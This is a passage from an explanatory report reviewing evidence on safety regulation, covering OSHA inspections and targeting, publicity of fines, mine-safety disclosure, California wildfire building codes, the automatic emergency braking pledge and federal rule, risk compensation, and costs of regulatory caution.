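Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers graded evidence. Cochrane marked studies down for being observational and for conflicting with one another. Of its 17 quantitative studies, only two assigned inspections randomly, and neither found a clear difference after a year. Tompa and colleagues used a "best-evidence" approach, in which they took the best studies available and checked whether they agreed. Under this approach, several good observational studies can count as strong evidence, though Cochrane would still consider them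 weak.

The reviews also covered different material. Tompa and colleagues used only peer-reviewed studies from 1990 to mid-2013, but they included research on new laws, smoking bans and awareness campaigns, which means that far fewer than all 43 of their studies dealt with inspections. They counted better compliance as a success in its own right. The Cochrane review set no starting date and selected studies that measured injuries, diseases or exposure to hazards, though it reported compliance too. It separated results by length of follow-up, which left few studies for each conclusion. The long-term finding rests on two studies, one of which found that injuries fell by 23 percent.

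The difference in results between inspections with and without penalties is weaker evidence for fines than it appears. Inspectors fine plants where they find violations, so a visit without a fine may have had no effect because the plant was already safe. Injuries at fined plants may also have fallen simply because the plants were recovering from an unusually bad year. To isolate the effect of a fine, researchers would need to compare fined and unfined plants with equally serious violations.

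Later reviews support the view that inspections reduce injuries, but their estimates of the effect differ. *Systematic literature review on the effects of occupational safety and health* (Andersen, Malmros and colleagues, 2019) combined 45 studies and found moderately strong evidence that safety laws and inspections reduce injuries and improve compliance. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) added newer research and estimated that the risk of injury was 25 percent lower at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3 to 43 percent). It found no studies of occupational diseases.

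Schubert and colleagues also report a much smaller estimate from *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg and colleagues, 2022). In that review, enforcement reduced the odds of an accident by 5 percent (interval 3 to 7 percent) over three years or more. The two reviews combined different studies and mixed different kinds of inspection, so neither average reliably predicts the effect of a particular programme. The California estimate lies between them and comes from a clearer comparison.

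### Does the threat of inspection work?

If inspections improved only the plants that inspectors visited, their total effect would be small, because inspectors visit so few. Tompa and colleagues found that the chance of an inspection did less to reduce injuries than a visit with a penalty. But the effect of the threat of inspection is hard to measure, because every firm in a country may face about the same threat.

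*Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) measured how inspections affected injuries at other workplaces that had not been chosen for inspection. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA software randomly chose which dangerous workplaces many local offices would inspect. After an inspection, the rate of injuries requiring days off work fell by 2.2 percent over four years at other sites owned by the same company, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region.

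Companies had a reason to respond this way, because once OSHA cites one site for a violation, it can treat the same violation at the company's other sites as a repeat offence, which carries a much higher maximum fine. A company may also change its procedures everywhere after an inspector finds a problem at one plant.

The researchers found no statistically significant effect on injuries at other companies, even those in the same industry and postcode area. The estimates all pointed to a slight reduction, so a small effect is possible. Managers may not have heard about inspections at nearby companies.

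Fines may deter violations more than inspections alone. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that EPA inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. They concluded that fines influence other firms through the regulator's reputation. This supports general deterrence, though for pollution rather than injuries.

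This research does not settle whether a regulator should make penalties more likely or larger. Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that a workplace's first inspection improves compliance most, and Cochrane concluded that longer or more frequent inspections probably do not improve it further. Both findings support inspecting workplaces that have not yet been inspected over returning to the same ones. Cochrane found no usable studies of prosecutions or forced closures, the most severe penalties, so the effect of severity is largely unmeasured.

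### Publicity as a penalty

A $40,000 fine may matter little to a company until its workers and customers read about it. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases about firms with unusually large fines to local newspapers and trade publications. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020), who had also worked on the California study, studied whether this publicity changed other firms' behaviour.

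OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release if the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines that high. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so firms could not aim to stay just below it. A firm fined $41,000 should therefore be much like one fined $39,000, and the two firms' neighbours should also be similar.

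Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. He looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of the fined firm. Where its fines were just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit than where they were just below. But regional offices did not always follow the rule, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The estimated effect of a press release was therefore

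0.45 ÷ 0.26 = 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

Workplaces near firms just below the cutoff averaged 2.4 violations, so this is a 73 percent reduction. The effect appeared within six months and lasted at least three years. It weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away. Violations at workplaces in other sectors did not change.

Johnson checked whether something other than publicity could explain the result. When he repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, only two of the regions he studied used the $40,000 cutoff, and those were the only regions where fines just above $40,000 were associated with fewer violations nearby.

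The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The draft estimated at least 40, because it counted only the roughly 20 nearby workplaces that OSHA happened to inspect. Both figures depend on earlier estimates of how much an inspection improves compliance, so they are rough comparisons.

Serious accidents seem to have fallen too, though chance probably made the draft's estimate too large. OSHA opens an inspection after a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Over three years, each group of workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections, a fall of 47 percent from an average of about 0.28. But if the change came only from the extra press releases, each one would have prevented about 0.13 ÷ 0.26 = 0.5 accidents, more than these groups normally had.

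Publicity worked only where trade unions were strong, including at workplaces without a union. Johnson interprets this as a sign that employers feared their workers' reaction. Violations not described in the press release fell at least as much as those that were, which suggests that employers were not just learning what OSHA was looking for. Customers can also react. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised widespread violations there.

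This makes it uncertain how well publicity would work today or elsewhere. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that unions and the local newspapers that printed the stories have declined. Newspapers might also lose interest if a regulator publicised every minor violation.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Publicity can change behaviour even when the information is already public. The US mine safety agency has published each mine's violations on its website since 2000. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' serious violations in their financial reports. They also had to notify investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

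Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. The 2016 working-paper version covers 2,726 mines in the first group, owned by 151 companies, and 23,533 in the second. After the law took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent in the first group relative to the second.

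The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but other explanations are possible. Inspectors might have become reluctant to record a serious violation once it would appear in a financial report. Minor citations should then have increased as inspectors downgraded serious ones, but they did not. Congress also passed the disclosure rule after a mining disaster, and public anger might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies. Christensen and colleagues therefore examined a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found that both groups had responded to it in much the same way.

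Investors reacted to the reports. When a company disclosed an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 percent on average, and mutual funds, especially those committed to socially responsible investment, reduced their holdings. The safety improvement also came with a fall in output per hour of work in coal mines, which raised labour costs by an amount equal to about 0.9 percent of revenue.

Inspectors must visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, so this result shows what disclosure added to enforcement. It does not show that disclosure would work without inspections. Without them, the companies would have had little to disclose.

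### What the studies cannot show about disasters

The California study was far too small to detect a change even in deaths. The 409 inspected firms employed about 14,000 people. At roughly the American average of 4 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, they would have had about one death every two years. Johnson's measure of serious accidents comes closer to the worst outcomes, but it still mostly covers accidents at single workplaces, such as fatal falls, not explosions that destroy a plant and its surroundings.

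Mining has more disasters to study, but still too few to show whether disclosure prevents them. The country had five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, or one every three years. If disclosure at every mine reduced disasters by 13 percent, as it reduced injuries in the study, it would prevent about one every 23 years. Researchers couldn't distinguish that from luck within a useful time. Disasters also might not fall as much as injuries, since some safety measures that prevent injuries, such as guardrails, don't stop gas from building up in a tunnel.

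An explosion at Upper Big Branch, an underground coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners in April 2010 and led to the disclosure rule. The law already required at least four inspections a year there. The disaster shows that frequent inspections do not guarantee safety, but not whether they make disasters less common, because nobody knows how many other mines would have exploded without inspections.

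## What happens when a safety standard is made compulsory or stricter?

Besides enforcing existing requirements through inspections and fines, a government can make a voluntary precaution compulsory or raise a standard that firms already meet. Houses and cars provide good evidence on such changes because records show when each one was built, which rules applied then, and often whether it later burned or crashed.

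### Wildfire building codes in California

In 1991, a wildfire in the hills of Oakland, California, killed 25 people and caused $1.5 billion in property damage. The state responded with a series of building rules. From 1997, new homes in regulated high-hazard areas needed a roof with the highest fire rating, meaning the material must resist a burning piece of wood for 90 minutes in a strong wind. In 2008, the state extended the rules to the rest of the house. Walls and eaves had to resist fire, vents needed a fine mesh to keep out embers, and windows and doors had to withstand fire for at least 20 minutes.

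These codes are compulsory wherever the state's own fire service provides protection. Elsewhere, local governments could accept or reject the state's maps of very hazardous zones, and the codes applied only where they accepted them. Some parts of California never had such codes. Neither did many fire-prone areas in nearby states, where public programmes used information and incentives to persuade owners to protect their homes.

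*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) used this patchwork to compare compulsory precautions with voluntary ones. Its data cover 55,408 single-family homes inside 112 wildfires in five states between 2003 and 2020. The fires destroyed 39 percent of the homes.

A fire can destroy the homes on one street and leave the next street undamaged, so the researchers compared homes of different ages on the same street in the same fire. They then checked whether newer homes also did better in areas without codes, because modern building methods in general could have explained the difference.

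In the areas under direct state control, homes built before 1998 burned down about as often as homes of the same age in areas without codes. Homes built between 1998 and 2007 were 11.2 percentage points less likely to burn down than the pre-1998 homes, and those built from 2008 on were 15.9 points less likely. In areas without codes, newer homes did only slightly better than old ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. After subtracting that difference, Baylis and Boomhower estimate that the codes reduced the chance of destruction by 13.1 points in state-controlled areas and by 12.2 points in the zones where local governments had a choice. Overall, a home built in 2008 or later was about 40 percent less likely to burn down than a 1990 home in the same fire.

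Homes built just before and just after the codes were similar in size and stood on similar slopes, which makes other explanations less likely. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because some owners of older homes had replaced their roofs with fire-resistant ones. These figures come from the 2021 draft, but the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026 also reports large benefits for the homes and their neighbours.

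The comparison areas show what persuasion achieved. From state inspections of homes after recent fires, Baylis and Boomhower estimate that about a third of owners take the precautions without a code. If every builder obeys the code, it changes the other two thirds, so the effect of the precautions themselves is

13.1 ÷ 0.67 = 19.5 percentage points.

This calculation uses the same instrumental-variable method as the one for inspections, but the instrument is the code instead of the random list. The one-third figure is based on patchy data, but even if the true figure were much higher, many homes would still be unprotected.

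Some of the benefit of building codes goes to neighbours, who did not pay for it. A house is about 2 percentage points more likely to burn down if one home built before the codes stands within 10 metres, and about 3 points more likely if two or more do. A home built under the codes at that distance adds almost no risk. Homes more than 40 metres away make no difference, as one would expect if the danger comes from flames spreading between houses. An owner who considers only the risk to their own home will therefore spend too little on protection, like the firm that bears only part of the harm from its accidents.

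Officials enforced the codes mainly when a house was built. Unlike the measures that many workplace rules require, a fire-resistant roof then keeps working for decades without another inspection. Enforcement was much weaker for the rules on existing homes, such as clearing vegetation.

### A promise to fit automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all their new vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, brokered the deal. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) sets out the terms.

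The target was 95 percent of cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3,900 kilograms) in the production year that began in September 2022. Carmakers had three more years to include vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. A company that missed the target would pay no fine, but IIHS published each company's progress.

The table shows the percentage of light vehicles from each of six of the companies that had qualifying brakes. The figures come from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year ends in August, and some companies could leave out vehicles with manual gearboxes.

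| Carmaker | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 92 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| Porsche | 38 | 55 | 70 | 96 |
| General Motors | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (now Stellantis) | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |

In 2020, five of the 20 companies had automatic brakes on fewer than half of their vehicles. Three years later, all 20 had met the target. Stellantis, the last company with heavier vehicles to equip, finished in August 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

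The companies kept their promise, but the 95 percent target applied to each company's whole production, with no separate target for large pickups and vans. In 2023, General Motors already met it with automatic emergency brakes on only 6 percent of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds.

NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the carmakers' promise would also make the brakes standard three years sooner than a regulation could. The gap has proved longer, because the federal rule that followed will not bind carmakers until September 2029 at the earliest, six years after they met the promise's main target.

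That gap probably overstates what the promise achieved. Some companies would have fitted the brakes anyway, because the brakes improved their cars' safety ratings and customers wanted them. NHTSA might also have written a rule sooner without a promise to rely on. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, told PBS in 2016 that the long deadline was "all about the auto companies saving money", since it spared them from redesigning vehicles early.

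Ratings alone would probably have left more cars without automatic brakes. About 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view technology when these were only part of NHTSA's ratings programme, while about 90 percent of new light vehicles had automatic brakes in 2022. The technologies differ in cost and appeal, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Automatic emergency brakes prevent many crashes. PARTS (2025), a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the government, matched vehicles' equipment with police reports and found that cars with these brakes had 49 percent fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. The reduction was 46 percent for 2015–2017 models and 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* found a reduction as high as 60 percent for crashes that injured someone. But the systems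 that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

### The stricter federal rule

The 2016 promise required only modest performance. IIHS tested the brakes at 12 and 25 miles per hour (about 20 and 40 kilometres per hour). A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in one test or by 5 in both, so a car could hit the vehicle in front at 15 miles per hour and pass. The system did not need to detect pedestrians.

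In 2024, on Congress's orders, NHTSA issued the final rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. It explained that it wanted to require more because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 miles per hour. In 2019, only about 1 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 or less, and 38 percent happened where the limit was 65 or more.

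| | 2016 promise | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact, in daylight and in darkness |
| Share of vehicles | 95 percent of each company's production | All new light vehicles |
| Deadline | 2023 (2026 with heavier vehicles) | September 2029; proposed change to 2031 |
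| If a company falls short | Bad publicity | Violation of federal law |

Stopping a car from 62 miles per hour is much harder than stopping it from 25, because it carries about six times as much energy. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

Carmakers' main trade association called the rule "disastrous", arguing that it would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without doing much for safety. The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

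On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change, although the title of its announcement, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the extension is final. The agency says it proposed the delay because 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in poor light. In 2024, however, it had pointed out that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid vehicles and pedestrian dummies, even at speeds above those in its existing test procedures.

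Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA itself estimates that the standard would save 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths. The number would be smaller if many carmakers met the standard early, or if they could not have built reliable systems by 2029 whatever the deadline.

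So far, every measured benefit of automatic braking in the United States comes from systems that carmakers installed without a federal requirement. The benefits of the stricter rule are still forecasts. But a voluntary standard that 20 companies could all accept was unlikely to require much of the weakest, and it let each company decide how well its brakes would perform at high speed and in the dark.

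### Do drivers use up the extra safety?

Forecasts of this kind may overstate a device's benefit, because drivers who feel safer may drive faster or pay less attention. Economists call this behavior risk compensation.

Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) made the best-known case that drivers can offset the benefits of safety rules. In the late 1960s, the United States had begun to require seat belts, padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman estimated how deaths had depended on factors such as speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers before the rules, and used those estimates to predict how many people would have died without them. Actual deaths were about as high as predicted, so he concluded that drivers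 had offset the benefit almost completely. Some of his data also suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

Drivers would have to take much greater risks to cancel out the benefit of a safety device. Suppose seat belts cut a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. Occupant deaths would stay the same only if the number of equally severe crashes rose by 25 percent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so pedestrian deaths should also rise by 25 percent if crashes involving them increase at the same rate. Deaths among people outside cars are therefore a useful test of whether drivers respond to safety devices by taking more risks.

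Peltzman's prediction assumed that past relationships would hold, and small changes to such a model can greatly change its forecast. Later researchers found less compensation by drivers. Crandall and Graham, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), found some signs of it, but the protection from the devices was much larger.

Cohen and Einav had a better comparison in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), because American states made belt use compulsory at different times. They used these laws as an instrument for belt use. Wearing belts reduced deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence that it made driving more dangerous for others. But the benefit was considerably smaller than the figure NHTSA used. A selection effect may have inflated that figure, since careful drivers are probably more likely to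 wear belts.

Complete compensation therefore looks wrong as a general rule, though drivers may partly compensate for devices they notice. The PARTS results largely avoid this problem because they count actual crashes. If automatic brakes have made drivers less attentive, the 49 percent reduction already accounts for the crashes this caused. That figure could still miss other kinds of harm, such as cars hitting trees because their drivers were looking at a phone.

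Estimates for car safety rules as a whole need more caution. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) examined for NHTSA the costs and benefits of 52 years of federal standards. In its summary, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, or about 16,500 a year. The trade magazine Collision Repair reports that the benefits came to $17.3 trillion and the costs to roughly $1 trillion.

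Nobody can observe deaths that were prevented, so the figure of 860,000 is an estimate. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, an earlier study in the same line of work, used a statistical model to calculate how many people would have died without each technology. Studies of seat belts and air bags usually measure how well the device protects people in a crash, so they would miss any extra crashes from careless driving. Carmakers would also have fitted some of the devices without a law, as they did with automatic brakes. Even if these problems mean the true benefit is only a quarter of the estimate, it is still more than four times the cost.

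### When caution moves the harm elsewhere

A strict rule can also do harm by keeping people from something safer than what they use instead. For example, a drug regulator that takes an extra year to approve a good drug harms the patients who go without it. These patients are much harder to see than those harmed by taking a dangerous drug that the regulator approved.

The United States sped up its drug reviews in 1992. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies began to pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It also estimated an extreme upper limit on the harm, about 56,000 years of life, by attributing to the law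 all the damage from drugs that companies submitted in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. This limit does not cover drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, so it is less extreme than it sounds, but slow reviews had clearly been harmful.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that drug approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be more dangerous, which could explain part of the pattern. But they also found signs that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion.

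These findings are compatible because a faster review is not necessarily a less strict one. Adding reviewers can shorten a review without lowering the standard of evidence, but a deadline can lower that standard even if the rule stays the same. A review can also be slow because the regulator is short of staff rather than because it is being careful.

Nuclear power shows the same kind of shift. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut down two large nuclear plants because of safety concerns after regulators tightened inspections. Severnini, in *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017), found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity. Air pollution rose near the coal plants that increased production most, and babies born there weighed less.

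Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimate that this cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly through deaths from the pollution of the fossil-fuel plants that ran instead. They used pollution levels to calculate the deaths rather than counting them directly. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that closing reactors in Japan raised electricity prices, people used less power, and more of them died in cold weather. They estimate that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

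That last comparison does not settle whether the closures were a mistake. The deaths they caused should be weighed against the accidents they prevented, which nobody can measure because such disasters are so rare. Jarvis and colleagues argue more usefully that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to think the German closures worthwhile. The German policy was also a ban, which is more extreme than a demanding safety standard. A standard that let the reactors run with better protection would not have caused the same harm from coal.

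### How much safety does extra strictness buy?

The first step can matter most, judging by the wildfire codes. The rules of the 1990s, which dealt mainly with roofs, were associated with an 11.2-percentage-point reduction in the chance of losing a home. The much longer list of 2008 was associated with a further reduction of 4.7 points. The second figure is uncertain because few homes in the study were built after 2008, but roofs are an obvious weak point, so it makes sense that fixing them would achieve more than fixing vents.

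Whether a given level of strictness is worth its cost also depends on how much danger there is to remove. Baylis and Boomhower put the extra cost of building to the 2008 code at $15,660 and the total loss when a home burns down at about $978,000. If a serious wildfire reaches a house with a probability of 0.45 percent a year, the code saves on average

0.45% × 19.5% × $978,000 ≈ $860 a year.

Over 40 years, with future savings discounted at 5 percent a year, this is worth about $15,000, so the code roughly pays for itself. Where fires are rarer, it costs more than it saves unless one counts other benefits, such as protection for owners with too little insurance. Close neighbours lower the fire risk at which the code breaks even, to 0.39 percent with one neighbour and 0.27 percent with four. Bringing an existing house up to the same standard costs about $62,760, four times as much, so it takes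 about four times the fire risk to break even. Applying the same rule to old and new houses across the state would waste a lot of money, even though the rule is well worth its cost for new houses in the most dangerous places.

Gains do not always shrink with each step, however. A standard for brakes that work at 25 miles per hour prevents many minor crashes, but most deaths happen at speeds it does not cover. NHTSA calculates that its stricter rule would cost between $550,000 and $680,000 per life saved, counting injuries prevented as an equivalent number of lives. The government usually values a life saved at up to $11.6 million. NHTSA's cost estimate assumes that 95 percent of cars would need only better software, which now looks optimistic given the agency's tests of 2025 models. Even at ten times the estimated cost, the rule would be worthwhile, provided that carmakers can make the brakes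 work.

If they can't, a stricter rule could start to do harm. A braking system tuned to react to every shadow on a dark road may also brake for no reason, and a truck close behind could hit the car. The 2024 rule includes tests for false alarms, and NHTSA is now asking for data on how often unexpected braking occurs and how dangerous it is. A fire-resistant roof has no comparable drawback, which is one reason a strict roofing rule is a safer choice than a strict rule for a technology still in development.

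## Does it matter which firms are inspected?

Sending the same inspectors to different workplaces could roughly double the number of injuries they prevent, according to simulations based on a lottery that OSHA ran for more than a decade. The choice of workplaces matters because inspectors can visit so few of them. Changing that choice also costs very little, whereas stricter standards cost money for either the regulator or the firms that must meet them.

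### OSHA's lottery among dangerous workplaces

Between 1999 and 2014, OSHA chose many of its planned inspections through a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. Li and Singleton had used the programme's cutoff to measure the effect of inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used a lottery within the programme instead. It worked in three steps:

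1. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous year. Each had at least 40 employees.
2. The following year, OSHA put the 3,500 or so workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers, against 2.3 in American private industry as a whole.
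3. Each local office estimated how many inspections it could carry out. If it could not cover its whole primary list, OSHA's software drew workplaces from the list at random. Offices that finished the primary list got a random draw from the secondary one.

The study covers the lists from 2001 to 2010. The lottery selected a workplace in 6,977 cases and did not select one in 9,164. Over five years, selected workplaces had about 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work, than workplaces that were not selected.

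This figure understates the effect of a visit, because the lottery only partly decided which workplaces got one. Four years after the list year, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the selected workplaces and 28 percent of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. That is close to the 9.4 percent in the California study.

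Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, interprets the results more cautiously. It relies on the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which covered four years and did not adjust for later visits to unselected workplaces. In that analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the foundation calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

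Inspections look worthwhile even if each one prevents only 0.8 serious injuries. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection yields about $125,000 in benefits, 35 times what it cost OSHA, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). They value a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about $43,000, more than 12 times the cost of roughly $3,400.

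A separate evaluation for the Department of Labor found no statistically significant effect of the programme overall. But it could rule out only reductions of more than 40 percent from inspections, so it does not contradict an estimate of 4 or 9 percent.

### Why the most dangerous plant may not be the best one to visit

A workplace with many injuries may have little that an inspector can change. Suppose an office can visit two of these three plants:

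| Plant | Injuries two years ago | Injuries expected this year | Share a visit would prevent | Injuries a visit would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Bottling plant | 18 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Warehouse | 12 | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |

The foundry already follows the rules, and most of its remaining injuries are strains that no rule covers. The bottling plant had one terrible year for injuries and has since replaced the machine that caused them. The warehouse has blocked aisles and untrained forklift drivers, and its managers would fix both if an inspector insisted.

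If the office ranks the plants by their old records, it visits the foundry and the bottling plant and prevents 1.0 injuries. If it ranks them by expected injuries, it visits the foundry and the warehouse and prevents 2.2. If it ranks them by how many injuries a visit would prevent, it visits the bottling plant and the warehouse and prevents 2.4, even though the foundry is the most dangerous of the three.

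Nobody knows the real values for the last three columns of the table, so Johnson and colleagues estimated them with machine learning. They randomly split the lottery sample in half and trained two kinds of model on the first half. One kind predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection. The other estimated how many injuries an inspection would prevent, by comparing selected and unselected workplaces with similar characteristics. Both used information such as past injuries, industry, working hours, earlier inspections and how promptly the firm paid its bills.

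The researchers then ranked the workplaces in the second half and checked how much inspections had reduced injuries among those with the highest scores. Testing on new cases matters because a model can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. They repeated this with 250 different splits and took the median result.

The injury predictions were good, accounting for about 70 percent of the variation in injuries among workplaces. Predictions of an inspection's effect are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one. The researchers could only compare group averages.

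They used these results to simulate what would have happened if OSHA had carried out the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
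| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

The best rule for choosing which firms to inspect would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' summary in The Regulatory Review. They value this at up to $850 million.

### A simple rule gets most of the gain

Three quarters of the improvement comes from using four years of records instead of one, which doesn't require machine learning. One bad year can put a workplace like the bottling plant on the priority list even if no hazards remain for an inspector to find.

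Ranking workplaces by predicted injuries worked at least as well as ranking them by the predicted effect of an inspection when the researchers trained their models on the lists up to 2006 and tested them on later ones. This is probably because workplaces with many injuries have more of them to prevent, and because the effect of a single inspection is small and hard to predict.

Some of the gain probably also comes from visiting larger workplaces. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate, while the machine-learning rules rank them by the number of injuries. A site with 2,000 workers and 3 injuries per 100 workers has 60 injuries a year, and a plant with 50 workers and 12 per 100 has 6. If a visit prevents 9 percent of injuries at either, it prevents about ten times as many at the large site. Lawmakers also use size to decide where oversight matters most when they write laws that cover only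 the largest AI developers.

But large sites take longer to inspect, and the simulations hold constant the number of inspections, not the hours spent on them. They may therefore overstate what OSHA could achieve with the same staff. Choosing sites by their number of injuries also gives less protection to workers in small workshops, who may face a far higher risk than workers at large sites.

The simulations only reorder workplaces that were already on OSHA's lists, so they cannot correct for dangerous workplaces that were never listed. The programme left out some of the highest-risk industries and worksites, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012).

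The simulations also assume that a new rule would not change behaviour at workplaces that inspectors do not visit. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoffs. Those just above the cutoff for the primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next. Yet among workplaces that the lottery did not select, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterward.

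However, this is weak evidence against general deterrence. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and it usually changed the cutoffs from year to year, so few managers could have known their risk of inspection had risen. Managers who knew that four bad years would lead to an inspection might react differently.

### Doubling inspections in India

Random inspections do much less good when they include clean plants as well as dirty ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat had strict pollution limits, and the regulator could close plants or cut off their utilities. But it had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so officials decided which ones to visit.

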